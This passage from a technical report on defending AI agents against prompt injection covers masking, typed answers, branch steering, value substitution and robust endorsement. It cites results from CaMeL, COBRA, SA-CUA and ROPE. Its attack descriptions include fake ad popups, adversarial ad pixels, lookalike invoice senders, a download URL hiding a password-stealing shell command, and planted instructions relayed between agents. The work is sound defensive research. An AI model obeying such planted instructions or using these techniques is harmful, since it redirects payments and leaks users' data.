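Nikolić and colleagues first tested the system on 100 tasks across ten websites they built. Half the tasks required hidden content. With each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), the masked agent completed about as many tasks as an agent that saw everything, but it cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much. About 15% of tasks cost less, probably because the page had less clutter.

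They then tested the agent on 41 types of task in GitLab, a real application for managing code. Typed answers were enough for most of them. The four that the models marked as impossible all needed free text, such as the name of a project's top contributor. For these, the agent could request a string, which it received only if the user approved the text. With this fallback, it performed as well as the undefended agent.

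This result is much better than the bug-fixing agent's, probably mostly because the tasks differ. Many of the website tasks depend on a single fact, such as how many votes a post has, which a typed answer can express fully. An agent that can ask follow-up questions also loses less when its first question is the wrong one.

For the attack test, Nikolić and colleagues started from WASP, a set of attacks planted in GitLab with 12 different goals, such as deleting a project. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they made them harder to resist in several ways:

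- The user's task now depended on whether an issue mentioned critical data loss, which forced the agent to find out what the issue contained.
- They rewrote the issue titles to look less suspicious.
- Another model revised the attacks for up to five rounds, using the target's reasoning from each failed attempt.

Against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence, 17% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the prompt reduced this to 8%, and masking reduced it to zero. The first two figures are imprecise because the test used only 12 goals. The zero is better supported because it also follows from the design, provided that the masking covers every untrusted element and the agent follows no instruction hidden in a typed value. The test counted only hijacked actions, so it would have missed an attack that merely made the quarantined model give the wrong answer about data loss.

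There is a realistic risk of leaving some untrusted elements unmasked. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left the issue descriptions unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded. Website owners could label untrusted content. The researchers labelled three sites by hand, and each took between 15 and 30 rules. They also had a model infer the labels from the structure of each page, after removing all the text so that an attacker could not influence the result. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

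### Calculating capacity

One way to compare these designs is by capacity. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, and the capacities of independent fields add. The one-bit figure for a boolean comes from Costa and colleagues. The other figures below are this report's own calculations from the published schemas, with assumed sizes where a schema sets no limit.

The mail assistant's tag has eight possible values, so it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the quarantined model can also return "no answer", there are nine possibilities and the capacity rises to 3.2 bits.

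For a code region in the bug-fixing handoff, suppose the repository has 1,000 files and line numbers go up to 1,000. The file index, the role and the two line numbers then give

log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 8 + 2 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 + 3 + 19.9 ≈ 33 bits

which corresponds to eight billion possible regions. Rejecting any region that ends before it starts would save only about one bit.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
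|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| The judge's choice of plan | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| The mail assistant's category tag | 8 | 3 bits |
| One calendar slot (nine a day for a week) | 63 | 6 bits |
| The two scores for one review | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| One code region | 8 billion | 33 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion | 33 bits |
| A bug-fixing handoff with five code regions | About 5 × 10⁵¹ | 172 bits |

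These are upper limits on what an attacker who fully controlled the answer could convey. One code region could encode any six-letter word, and five could encode 34 letters, which is enough for a short command. The privileged agent would still have to decode the numbers as text, which it has no obvious reason to do. Limiting the number of regions reduces this risk further. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small maximum for arrays but don't specify one for this handoff.

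A tighter schema can often reduce capacity without losing much that the agent needs. If the quarantined agent identified a code region by picking one of, say, 20 functions in a file instead of giving two line numbers, its answer would carry about 17 bits instead of 33. Numeric ranges in Untrusted Content Masking, which the agent chooses, should also be as narrow as the task allows. Five integers between zero and a million convey about 100 bits, compared with about 17 for five questions with ten options each.

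The attacker's influence also adds up over repeated answers. If the planner keeps every category tag in one context, an attacker who sends the firm 100 emails controls 100 tags, or 300 bits. Starting a new context for each email keeps the limit at three bits per decision.

Restricting the answer to a fixed type does little to protect a payee account number. A ten-digit integer type keeps sentences out of the account field, but it allows the attacker's account number as well as the supplier's.

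## What an attacker can still choose within a permitted type

Restricting an answer to a type keeps new instructions from reaching the planner, but it does not make the answer true. Nikolić and colleagues analyse their masking system on the assumption that the attacker can choose any answer the type permits. Anyone evaluating an endorsement step should assume the same, because the quarantined model reads the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it.

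An attacker restricted to a permitted type can still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, substitute a false value of that type, assemble text from many small answers, or hide text in a field such as a web address.

### Branch steering

Suppose the mail assistant holds back a payment until the supplier confirms that the goods have shipped. The quarantined model reads the latest email and answers yes or no. If the supplier falsely writes that the goods have shipped, the model answers "yes" and the assistant pays, taking only steps that the planner wrote.

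*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) named this attack branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete program before it sees anything. When the program runs, it queries a quarantined vision model for the location of a button, or for whether the screen matches a description, and branches on the answer.

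These programs are long because the planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear. They average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depend on a model's answer, and an attacker can target each of those. The design is usable but completes fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, it completed 31 of the 109 tasks that Sonnet had completed alone, or 62 when allowed five attempts.

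The first attack uses cookie notices. Most plans for web tasks include a routine that looks for a cookie popup and clicks "accept". Foerster and colleagues put a fake popup inside an advertisement. The vision model returned its position, and the click took the agent to the attacker's page. Sites that host advertisements often check where the links lead, so in a second version the advertisement led to a harmless intermediate site that did no such checking, where another fake popup linked to the attacker's page. This works because the routine runs again on every page and looks for a popup regardless of how far the task has progressed.

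They tried two defences, both based on a second opinion:

- One model compared the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, in which ordinary image advertisements carry the label "Advertisement". It caught six of ten attacks. Advertisements that include their own code can replace the label.
- A stronger setting added a model from a different company, which checked the screenshot. Against advertisements with their own code, it caught five of ten attacks.

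These defences also raised false alarms on four and three of 17 harmless tasks respectively, nearly always because they mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. Narrow questions help a little. Some attacks failed because the plan specified a button, which an image advertisement cannot contain.

The second attack changed the pixels of an advertisement on a medicines website. The altered advertisement looks like random noise to a person. The task was to open a database of natural products, but the vision model clicked on a particular drug and generated an explanation that the drug was a natural product. The explanation matched the request, so the click passed even under the stronger setting. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this on one page, and computing the pixels required access to the vision model's internals.

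How much harm branch steering can do depends on what the plan already contains:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A search for something predictable, such as a cookie popup | One |
| Make the task fail | Any search | One |
| Transfer money | A payment step, reached while the agent is logged in | At least two that fit together, such as the recipient field and the confirm button |
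| Leak data | A step that reads the data and a later one that sends it | One for each step |
| Add an action that the planner never wrote | Impossible | None would work |

Foerster and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because few browsing tasks include a payment. It is less reassuring for the mail assistant, whose job is to pay suppliers. Its plans regularly include a payment step, and it calls a payment tool directly instead of finding fields on a screen, so a single false answer may be enough for an attack to succeed.

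### Limiting what each branch may do

COBRA, a defence that Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, published in October, accepts that an attacker may influence an answer and limits what can follow from it. It works like this:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
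2. The planner then adds limits to each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may put in each field. If the task needs a sensitive value that no trusted source supplies, the system asks the user before anything runs.
3. During the run, the quarantined model reports what is on the screen in a declared type, and ordinary code chooses the branch.
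4. The system applies that branch's limits together with those of any branch around it. The limits lapse when the program leaves the branch.
5. Two proxies, which are programs that sit between the agent and the network, check every outgoing web request and every tool call against the limits.

The last step avoids a difficulty with computer-use agents, which is that a click might open a tab or confirm a transfer. The proxy instead checks the request that the click produces, which has a fixed meaning. If a branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request for $80, even if the agent misidentified what it was clicking on.

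Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. On the 74 cases that simpler agents can also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against Foerster and colleagues' earlier design. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% succeeded, so the protections were clearly what stopped them.

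The zero covers only attacks whose harmful action breaks a limit in force at that point, and COBRA enforces those same limits. A false answer that sends the agent down an approved branch, and stays within what that branch allows, would not count as a successful attack. The shipping example is such a case. COBRA could make sure that the payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount, but the firm would still have paid for goods that nobody sent.

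COBRA's results on older benchmarks depend heavily on the approved descriptions. Without a description of a website's operations, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. Under that restriction alone, 14 of 19 attacks in WASP, the set of GitLab and Reddit attacks described earlier, succeeded because they misused the site the agent was supposed to be on. In one, the user wanted to comment on an issue and the attack tried to create an access key for the repository. With descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment's text, which no such rule can check.

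Few websites publish these descriptions. A crawler that drafts them automatically found every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks, and its drafts still need human review. COBRA also cannot limit a value that never appears in a request. If a shop's checkout sends only item numbers, the proxy has no total to check, and the agent has to trust the price on the screen.

COBRA kept 97% of the earlier design's performance on STEER-Bench tasks without attacks. But on 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, compared with 51.0% as an undefended agent.

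### Value substitution

In branch steering, the attacker picks among the planner's options. In value substitution, the plan and the branch can both be exactly what the user wanted, but the attacker replaces the correct value with another of the same type, such as a different ten-digit account number.

The most direct test is RTC-value, a set of 78 tasks from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026). In each task, the agent needs a value, the correct value is available, and an attacker has planted a false one. The attacker controls a single channel, such as a forum comment or an incoming email, and cannot see the user's request.

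| Setting | Tasks | What the user wants | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 40 | Install a plugin for a text editor, using a forum thread | A different download address, with fake replies warning that the real version is unsafe |
| Email | 8 | Send a confidential sales report to a colleague | A message from a lookalike address, such as a misspelled company domain |
| Email | 10 | Unsubscribe from some newsletters | An extra newsletter whose "unsubscribe" link downloads a file |
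| Email | 10 | Collect attachments from named suppliers | A fake invoice or quote from a similar domain |
| GitLab | 10 | Add a teammate to a project, update a software dependency or deal with open issues | A lookalike account, or an extra source from which to install packages |

The invoice tasks closely resemble the mail assistant's situation. The real supplier writes from acme-supplies.com and the impostor from acme-suppliers.com, and in some versions the fake invoice carries the correct invoice number. The agent can tell them apart only by checking the exact sender address against a document of open invoices on the user's computer.

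Seip and colleagues ran two unprotected agents on these tasks. The attack succeeded in at least one of three runs on 43.6% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, and in a single run on 38.5% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Because the attack had more chances to succeed against Qwen, these figures don't show which model is more vulnerable to it.

Both agents did much better against instructions that had little to do with the task, which succeeded only 4.8% and 7.1% of the time on 42 tasks adapted from WASP. Attacks that presented a harmful command as a necessary first step worked about as well as false values, succeeding 46.2% and 38.5% of the time. Success seems to depend on how well the planted text fits the task, and false values fit it perfectly.

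These agents could see the whole screen and had no type restriction, so the rates measure how convincing the false values are. Most of the values would pass a strict type check, because a lookalike email address is still a valid email address. Types might even make these attacks slightly more effective, because a planner that receives only an address cannot detect odd wording in the message around it.

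CaMeL for computer use was never hijacked on RTC-value, but it completed only 18.8% of the tasks with one model and 29.5% with the other. It often failed before the false value could affect its actions, for instance by trying to click a web address that was not a link, so the absence of hijacks is weak evidence that it resists these attacks. The next section covers SA-CUA, the defence that Seip and colleagues propose, which compares values with trusted sources.

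They also tried ten difficult tasks, drawn from several of their test sets, on two Claude models with Anthropic's default safety classifiers switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Two attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. Both used an email from a lookalike sender, and the model sent the sales report to the impostor. Stronger models may well be better at spotting false values, but ten tasks are too few to tell. A model that attackers could hijack 20% of the time would still resist all ten attacks about once in nine tries.

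An attacker can also change which item the agent acts on. When an agent searches a list of repositories or issues for the one the user described, the attacker can add an entry that makes the quarantined model report a match. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking. They suggest having the model check every candidate instead of stopping at the first match, and treating two matches as a sign of tampering.

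Averages are harder to corrupt. If the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call, an instruction hidden in one review cannot affect the scores of the others. Attackers need to write about half the reviews to move the median wherever they like, though for a product with two reviews that is just one.

### Text rebuilt from small answers

Many small answers can together encode a message, which is why Jacob and colleagues limit arrays and Nikolić and colleagues limit questions. For example, a list of integers that looks like a set of quantities might spell "pay" in standard character codes (112, 97, 121).

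When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, they let the planner read booleans, because FIDES plans one step at a time and the planner has to see some answers to choose the next step. They then noticed that the planner could query the same stored text indefinitely. They therefore capped each task at 15 screen actions and 70 function calls in total, and let the planner use any one variable at most five times. Seventy yes-or-no answers could still encode about 14 letters, so the limit on each variable matters.

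An attacker can also split an instruction across several items on the screen. SA-CUA normally hides text written by outsiders but can reveal items too simple to contain an instruction, such as prices, dates and file sizes. It keeps such an item hidden when neighbouring items in the same row or column would also become visible, because together they might form a sentence.

This is the least worrying of the attacks for the mail assistant, because the planner writes the questions and doesn't need to spell out a supplier's note letter by letter unless the user's task requires it. A task such as "Tell me who signed this" might require it, and so needs an opaque variable.

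### Types that are text in disguise

Some types that look restrictive, such as "URL" or "file name", can hold a whole sentence with hyphens in place of the spaces. If a supplier attaches a file named "invoice-0417-account-closed-use-new-details-in-note.pdf", a planner that reads the file name also reads the supplier's message. The controller can prevent this by renaming the attachments "attachment-1.pdf", "attachment-2.pdf" and so on before the planner sees the list.

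WASP includes attacks that hide instructions in the part of a web address after the "#" sign, where they look like part of an ordinary link. When the agent clicks the link, the instructions appear in the browser's address bar.

In half of the Reddit tasks in RTC-value, the false download address also contains a shell command. When the agent pastes the address into a terminal, the computer runs that command first. The command collects passwords and other settings and adds them to the address, so the download request sends them to the attacker's server. These addresses contain spaces and vertical bars, which a standard web address cannot include unencoded, so a strict parser would reject them, but a check that the text starts with "http" would not.

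A value that one agent handles safely can also become an instruction when it reaches another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which included a planted instruction. The coordinating agent stored the summary without reading it, then inserted it into a message asking the third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent treated the entire message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

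The failure was rare in broader tests. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12.9% with no protection and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. The rate fell to zero when agents passed untrusted values to one another separately from the instructions. The mail assistant would have the same weakness if it included a supplier's note in a request to a scheduling agent.

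A designer has to know what will eventually read each typed field. A file name used only to store a file on disk can be almost anything. If a language model or a command line will read the name, its type needs to specify the allowed characters, length and structure.

### Capacity does not measure harm

Capacity does not measure what the agent does with an answer. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to send an agent down a harmful branch. The mail assistant shows how large an effect a low-capacity answer can have.

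Suppose an email announces that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant handles it as follows:

1. The controller stores the new account number in an opaque variable.
2. The quarantined model answers one question: is this change of bank details genuine?
3. If the answer is "yes", the controller replaces the number in the firm's register with the stored one.

The planner has received one bit. If the email is forged and the answer is "yes", next month's payment of, say, $80,000 goes to the attacker, because endorsing the answer in effect endorsed the account number too. The account number carries about 33 bits, but the capacity doesn't include them because the planner never saw the number.

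A bug-fixing agent might accept three line numbers in a file of 1,000 lines, which allows a billion combinations, or about 30 bits. Whichever combination the attacker picks, the agent looks in the wrong place and finds nothing, and a developer loses perhaps half an hour. If that time is worth $50, the damage is less than $2 per bit, compared with $80,000 per bit in the other case.

The figure to look at is the worst loss over all permitted answers. If A is the set of permitted answers and L(a) is the loss when the attacker picks answer a, then

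worst loss = max L(a), taken over every a in A

The damage an attacker can do depends on the plan as much as on the type. If the bug-fixing agent deleted the lines it was given, an attacker could do serious damage with 30 bits. If a "yes" about the bank details only led someone to phone the supplier on a known number, a false "yes" would result in nothing worse than an unnecessary call.

Working through the mail assistant's answers in this way gives a more useful result than counting bits:

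| Answer the attacker picks | What the plan does | Worst result | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice" | Pays the standing amount to the account in the register | An early or second payment to a real supplier | Paying only what the firm's ledger shows as owing |
| "Delivery notice" | Marks the order as delivered | The firm pays for goods that never came | Waiting for the warehouse's own record |
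| "Query" | Forwards the email to staff | Wasted time | A daily limit on each sender |
| "Yes, the new bank details are genuine" | Replaces the account number | The next payment goes to the attacker | Evidence from outside the email |

A tighter type would not help with any of these. The first three answers are tolerable once the plan limits what can follow from them. The last is not tolerable even then, because that branch exists to accept an account number the firm has never used.

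### Is false information a separate problem?

Jacob and colleagues' definition of prompt injection excludes much of this. They define it as input that makes a model depart from its task, and false information does not change the task. An agent that pays a forged invoice is still doing what its user asked, just as a clerk would be. On this view, false information is an old problem that firms already handle with purchase orders and phone calls, and it is unfair to count it against a defence whose designers never claimed to stop it.

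The reply is correct about what types can guarantee, and it is sufficient for many values. If the user asked for the supplier's view, the supplier is entitled to give it. A supplier that gives the wrong delivery date has misled the firm, but no software could have detected the error from the email alone. Nikolić and colleagues add that when nothing important depends on a false value, it usually makes the system somewhat less useful but does not breach security.

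This argument is much weaker when the falsehood comes from the model. An email with no false statement that a person would notice can still carry a hidden instruction telling the quarantined model to answer "yes". If the model obeys, it has departed from its task, which is prompt injection by Jacob and colleagues' own definition, even though the planner has not been hijacked. The altered advertisement on the medicines site is a clear example, because it contained no false statement that a human could read and the agent still clicked on the wrong thing.

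The reply also fails when the endorsement itself created the risk. The strict policy would have stopped the assistant from paying any account number taken from an email. Someone relaxed that rule because the value had a safe type. If the type was the only reason for trusting the number, the firm now allows payments it used to refuse, and any convincing email can redirect them.

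## Checking a value against evidence the attacker does not control

The mail assistant needs evidence from outside the email before it can trust an account number. Seip and colleagues generalise this requirement in SA-CUA, their defence for agents that operate a computer. They call it robust endorsement, meaning that the value being checked must not be able to influence the check or what the system compares it with.

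### How the check works

Robust endorsement has two steps:

1. A component that never sees the candidate value works out what the value should be, using only trusted sources. The result can be a single value, a short list or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code puts the candidate into a standard form, for example by removing spaces, and tests whether it matches. The whole value has to match, because an attacker could easily wrap the right answer inside a longer string.

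Let E be the set of acceptable values and c the candidate. The system endorses c only if

norm(c) ∈ E

where norm puts a value into its standard form. The attacker chooses c but has no say in E. If E contains only the supplier's real account number, the attacker can either send that number or make the check fail. If E has twenty members, the attacker can pick any of the twenty.

An attacker can always make the check fail, so what the agent does after a failure must also be safe. If an assistant responded to a mismatch by replying to the email and asking for the right number, the sender would again decide which number it used.

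Choudhary and colleagues' bounded endorsement, described earlier, also fixes its rules in advance but does not test whether the value is the right one.

The principle comes from research on declassification, which *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, extended to endorsement. Garby and colleagues use "robust endorsement" more narrowly, to mean using the marks described earlier to stop chains of endorsements, and have not yet defined it exactly. They give two short programs that always return the same value with the same label, but only one lets untrusted data control whether an endorsement happens. Comparing outputs would never reveal this difference, so an auditor has to read the code.

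### Why a second model is not independent evidence

Asking another model whether the value looks right breaks the principle, because the value becomes part of the prompt that determines whether it is accepted. Seip and colleagues give the example of a package name that begins "this-is-the-right-package", which could sway the model's answer.

Attacks on models that act as judges are well documented. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, which searches for a string that makes a judge prefer the attacker's answer. The attacker writes only one of the candidate answers and doesn't see the others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured success rates of up to 73.8% against five judge models. Some of these models were very small, so the rate is weak evidence about the best current models.

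*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences for agents that call tools. One of them, DRIFT, sends consequential actions to a model that judges whether they fit the user's intent. When an optimiser reworded the injected text, attack success against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with one agent model. Rewording made almost no difference against the paper's own defence, also called ROPE, which uses ordinary code to compare values with trusted sources.

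A strict type would prevent some of this, since an attacker can't fit an argument into ten digits. But a judge that sees only those digits has no basis for a decision unless it also has the supplier's real number, in which case a simple comparison is enough.

Models can still help work out the expected value. For example, a model can name a suitable package without seeing the one suggested on the forum. It may choose the wrong package, but the forum's content cannot cause that error.

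### SA-CUA's sources of evidence

SA-CUA starts with the whole screen masked and reveals only what outsiders cannot change. A model writes the rules for what to reveal in advance, using the accessibility tree, the structured description of the screen that screen readers use. Before the model sees the tree, software replaces each piece of text in it with its length. A final audit reads the text but can only delete rules, so an attacker who fooled it could not reveal anything new.

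On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA's rules hid all free text from outsiders. A model that instead listed what to hide, as in the masking system from Nikolić and colleagues, missed between 36.7% and 44.1% of that text on the web pages. However, SA-CUA's rules also hid between 61.8% and 76.8% of the trusted elements.

When the planner needs something from a masked region, the quarantined model returns it as a typed opaque variable. The planner must endorse the variable before reading it or using it in a consequential action. Each type has its own list of permitted checks. The system rejects free text and booleans because it can rarely verify a bare "yes".

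The simplest evidence is the user's instruction. When the user asks for a package by name, a candidate name passes only if it appears in the request as a whole term. SA-CUA rejects very short values and common words because they could match by accident.

If the user described something without naming it, the system can use the planner's prior knowledge. A model answers the question from memory, without seeing the screen or the candidate, and the code compares its answer with the candidate. The planner can also list several acceptable answers itself. This evidence is weaker if the model makes predictable mistakes, because an attacker could find a wrong package name that popular models tend to produce, publish malware under it and recommend it in a forum. The model's answer would then match the malicious candidate.

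When the value identifies a person, the system checks it against a contact book that the user maintains. In one test, the user wanted to send a sales report to a colleague, Lisa Wong, and the inbox contained two messages signed with her name. The newer one came from a lookalike Gmail address. The planner took her real address from the contact book, and the software showed it only the inbox row whose sender matched that address exactly. The planner could then reply to the right message without reading any message text.

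A system can look up software packages in a registry. Only approved maintainers can add packages to the Ubuntu and Debian archives or to Docker's official images, so SA-CUA accepts a name it finds there. Anyone can publish on PyPI (the main index of Python packages), npm or GitHub, so names found there need a second check. Even a curated registry shows only that a package exists, not that the user wanted it. Seip and colleagues count a match in the Ubuntu archive as sufficient for installing htop, a system monitor. On its own, that check would also let an attacker substitute any of the many other packages in the archive.

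An allowlisted source, a website that the user or operator has approved, can give more specific evidence. A quarantined model that hasn't seen the candidate value looks for the answer on the approved site, and code compares its answer with the candidate. The question and search terms must come from trusted context, or the attacker could choose the evidence. In one run, a Reddit thread gave the address of a text-editor plugin as github.com/tpepe, but the real author's account is tpope. The model remembered the name as tpope, and a first search was inconclusive. A second search confirmed tpope, and the agent downloaded the real plugin.

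Shell commands are the hardest case, because no restriction on characters would allow a command that installs a program and block one that deletes a bank statement. SA-CUA therefore takes each command apart:

1. A parser splits it into programs, options and arguments. It refuses anything it cannot analyse, such as loops, unknown programs and commands nested inside others.
2. The software looks up what each program is able to do, and refuses the command if this exceeds what the planner declared for the task.
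3. The arguments then need evidence. They can appear in the user's request, pass individual checks or match a command on an approved page.
4. The software writes the command again from the checked parts and discards the original text.

In one test, a comment told the agent to shut down the computer's printing service before downloading a project called ChatOverflow. The planner had declared that it needed to download and write files. Stopping a service requires a different capability, so the system refused to do it, both on its own and when the attacker combined it with the download. The system allowed the download because a separate search of GitHub led to the same project.

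### A worked example: termcolor

Suppose the user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and a forum post recommends termcolor. The name is correct, but it carries the post's untrusted label. The planner can try the following:

1. It compares the name with the user's request, which describes the package without naming it, so there is no match.
2. It looks the name up on PyPI. The name is there, but this is not enough because anyone can publish on PyPI.
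3. It would like to search PyPI for packages that fit the description, but PyPI has no keyword search.
4. It asks a model to name the package from memory, or lists five packages that would do. If termcolor is among the answers, the system endorses it.

If the post had recommended a malicious package called, say, termcolor-secure, the last check would have failed. It would also have failed for a legitimate new package absent from the model's training data.

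When the planner can already name the one expected package, it has little need for the forum, and Seip and colleagues acknowledge that a request naming termcolor would make the screen mostly unnecessary. With five candidates, the post at least determines which one the agent installs. Under robust endorsement, the agent can use untrusted text to confirm an answer or choose among known answers, but it can never learn anything from that text that its trusted sources lack.

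### Checking a payee against the supplier register

For the mail assistant, the evidence is the firm's supplier register. The check would go like this:

1. The assistant identifies the supplier from an open order in the firm's ledger.
2. It reads that supplier's account numbers from the register.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number from the email as a ten-digit value.
4. Code removes any spaces and compares the numbers. If one matches, the payment can go ahead. Otherwise the assistant holds the payment and alerts the accounts staff.

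When a supplier has only one account on file, the assistant could ignore the number in the email and pay that account. Comparing the two numbers is still useful because a mismatch may be the first sign of fraud. When the supplier has two accounts on file, perhaps for different currencies, the email can determine which one the assistant pays.

The supplier's identity must also come from trusted data. If the assistant took the name from the email, an attacker could name any supplier in the register, and the firm would pay the wrong one.

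ROPE applies similar checks to tool calls in general. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted information chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. Under these rules, a value may have to appear in one of three places:

- the user's request;
- a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named;
- the user's own protected records.

Code then enforces the rules at every call. It also checks where a value begins and ends, so a record that mentions notevil.com does not authorise evil.com.

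Unlike SA-CUA's planner, the agent in ROPE reads everything, including the attacker's text, so an injected instruction can still influence which of the accepted values it chooses. If the rule for a payment accepts any account number in the register, a hijacked agent could pay the wrong supplier, though not the attacker's own account. The four steps above avoid this by comparing the number with a single supplier's entry.

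Accepting numbers from authenticated emails would be riskier, because authentication exposes a lookalike address but cannot detect a thief who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox.

The register must also stay uncorrupted while the agent is working. Ma and colleagues prove that it will if every value the agent writes to it either comes from the platform or has passed a check at least as strict as every later check that relies on that value. The assistant in the bank-details example violates this condition because it updated the register after a single yes-or-no answer. Once a forged account number is in the register, the attacker's next invoice will match it.

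Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans as they go. When there were no attacks, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of the tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it. ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%.

Attack success depends on which model chooses the rules. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini-3-Flash raised it to 5.8%, because the weaker model relaxed 67 of the default rules. Forbidding it to relax any rules reduced attack success to zero, but task completion with the weaker models was then only 15.0% to 18.3%.

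### How well SA-CUA performed

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA on any of the 185 tasks with planted attacks. None succeeded against CaMeL's version for computer use either, so the two differ mainly in how many tasks they complete. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, first with Qwen3.8-27B and then with GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner.

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
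|---|---|---|---|
| 42 adapted from WASP | 81.7% / 97.6% | 61.1% / 73.8% | 88.9% / 100% |
| 65 with a harmful "first step" | 95.4% / 98.5% | 18.5% / 27.7% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
| 78 with a false value (RTC-value) | 53.4% / 60.3% | 18.8% / 29.5% | 50.9% / 69.2% |
| 36 desktop tasks from OSWorld, no attacks | 58.3% / 58.3% | 8.3% / 8.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| 99 website tasks from Nikolić and colleagues, no attacks | 90.9% / 91.9% | 9.1% / 19.2% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

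SA-CUA does best on the tasks with attacks, where it comes close to the unprotected agent or beats it. Seip and colleagues developed its checks alongside those tasks and designed the RTC-value tasks so that a trusted source always leads to the correct value. The last two rows come from benchmarks they did not alter, where SA-CUA completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Those rows are probably a better guide to how it would do on new tasks.

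Endorsement also accounts for less of the security than one might infer from the zero attack success rates. In a single run with Qwen, Seip and colleagues removed the endorsement tools and the policy checks, so that typed answers went straight to the planner. Attack success rose to only 3.8% on RTC-value and 1.5% on the tasks with a harmful first step, because masking had already stopped nearly all the other attacks. Seip and colleagues prepared all their attacks in advance and report none that adapted to the endorsement checks, whereas Ma and colleagues tested ROPE against attacks optimised to defeat it.

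SA-CUA did worst on email. With the two models, it completed 83% and 100% of the RTC-value tasks on Reddit, but only 8% and 36% of those in the mail program Thunderbird. The Thunderbird tasks were long, most of the screen was masked, and the agent struggled to endorse the values it needed. An assistant that calls a mail tool should have less trouble because it receives each sender's address as a separate field.

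A successful run with GPT-5.6-Luna used about 580,000 planner tokens, 7.5 times as many as the unprotected agent. About 73% of those tokens were fixed instructions and tool descriptions, resent with every request. Model providers charge less for repeated text under prompt caching, which lowers the ratio to 4.2.

### When there is no independent evidence

Some values appear only in untrusted content. In one of the website tasks, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a shop whose account number appears only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent completes this task, but SA-CUA cannot. SA-CUA could still report the number to the user, because reporting is not a consequential action.

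ROPE has the same problem with an electricity bill whose account number appears nowhere else. In the runs without attacks, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the failed tasks. In 83 of these, the correct value came only from a source that an attacker could have written to.

Garby and colleagues treat the user's request as permission to trust the bill. That would get the bill paid, but they acknowledge that nothing in their formalism then limits which account number is accepted. The equivalent case for the mail assistant is a new supplier, which someone at the firm has to add to the register by a separate route before the assistant can pay its first invoice.

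Outsiders can also edit some reference sources. SA-CUA uses GitHub as an authority, even though anyone can create a project there, because some project names cannot be checked anywhere else. An attacker who knew roughly what users search for could publish a project that ranks highly for those words and then recommend it on Reddit. GitHub would then appear to confirm the Reddit post independently. The tests by Seip and colleagues do not rule out this attack because, although some included malicious projects on GitHub, they confined the injected text to the site where each task began.

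Vague requests leave nothing to compare a value with. If the user tells the agent to follow the instructions on the screen, the attacker's text defines the task. SA-CUA uses a classifier to catch such requests before it starts and asks the user to be more specific. In the tests, it flagged every deliberately vague request, and the researchers automatically substituted a version that described the goal, which a real user would have had to write. Even a good description is harder to work with than an exact name. On the tasks with a harmful first step, SA-CUA completed at least 98.7% of those with specific instructions, but only 83.3% and 61.5% of those that described what the user wanted.

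SA-CUA does not protect secrets. Seip and colleagues note that the agent could still reveal confidential information in a public Reddit post. Likewise, the mail assistant could pay the right amount to the right account but still include another supplier's prices in the payment reference.

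## Cleaning text with sanitizers, and why this fails for natural language

The mail assistant has nothing to check a supplier's free-text note against, because the note is useful only when it contains new information. A designer might instead try to clean the note by removing anything that could act as an instruction, and then treat the rest as trusted. Web developers have long handled user input this way, but the method works for them under a condition that natural language does not meet.

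### How web programs endorse input

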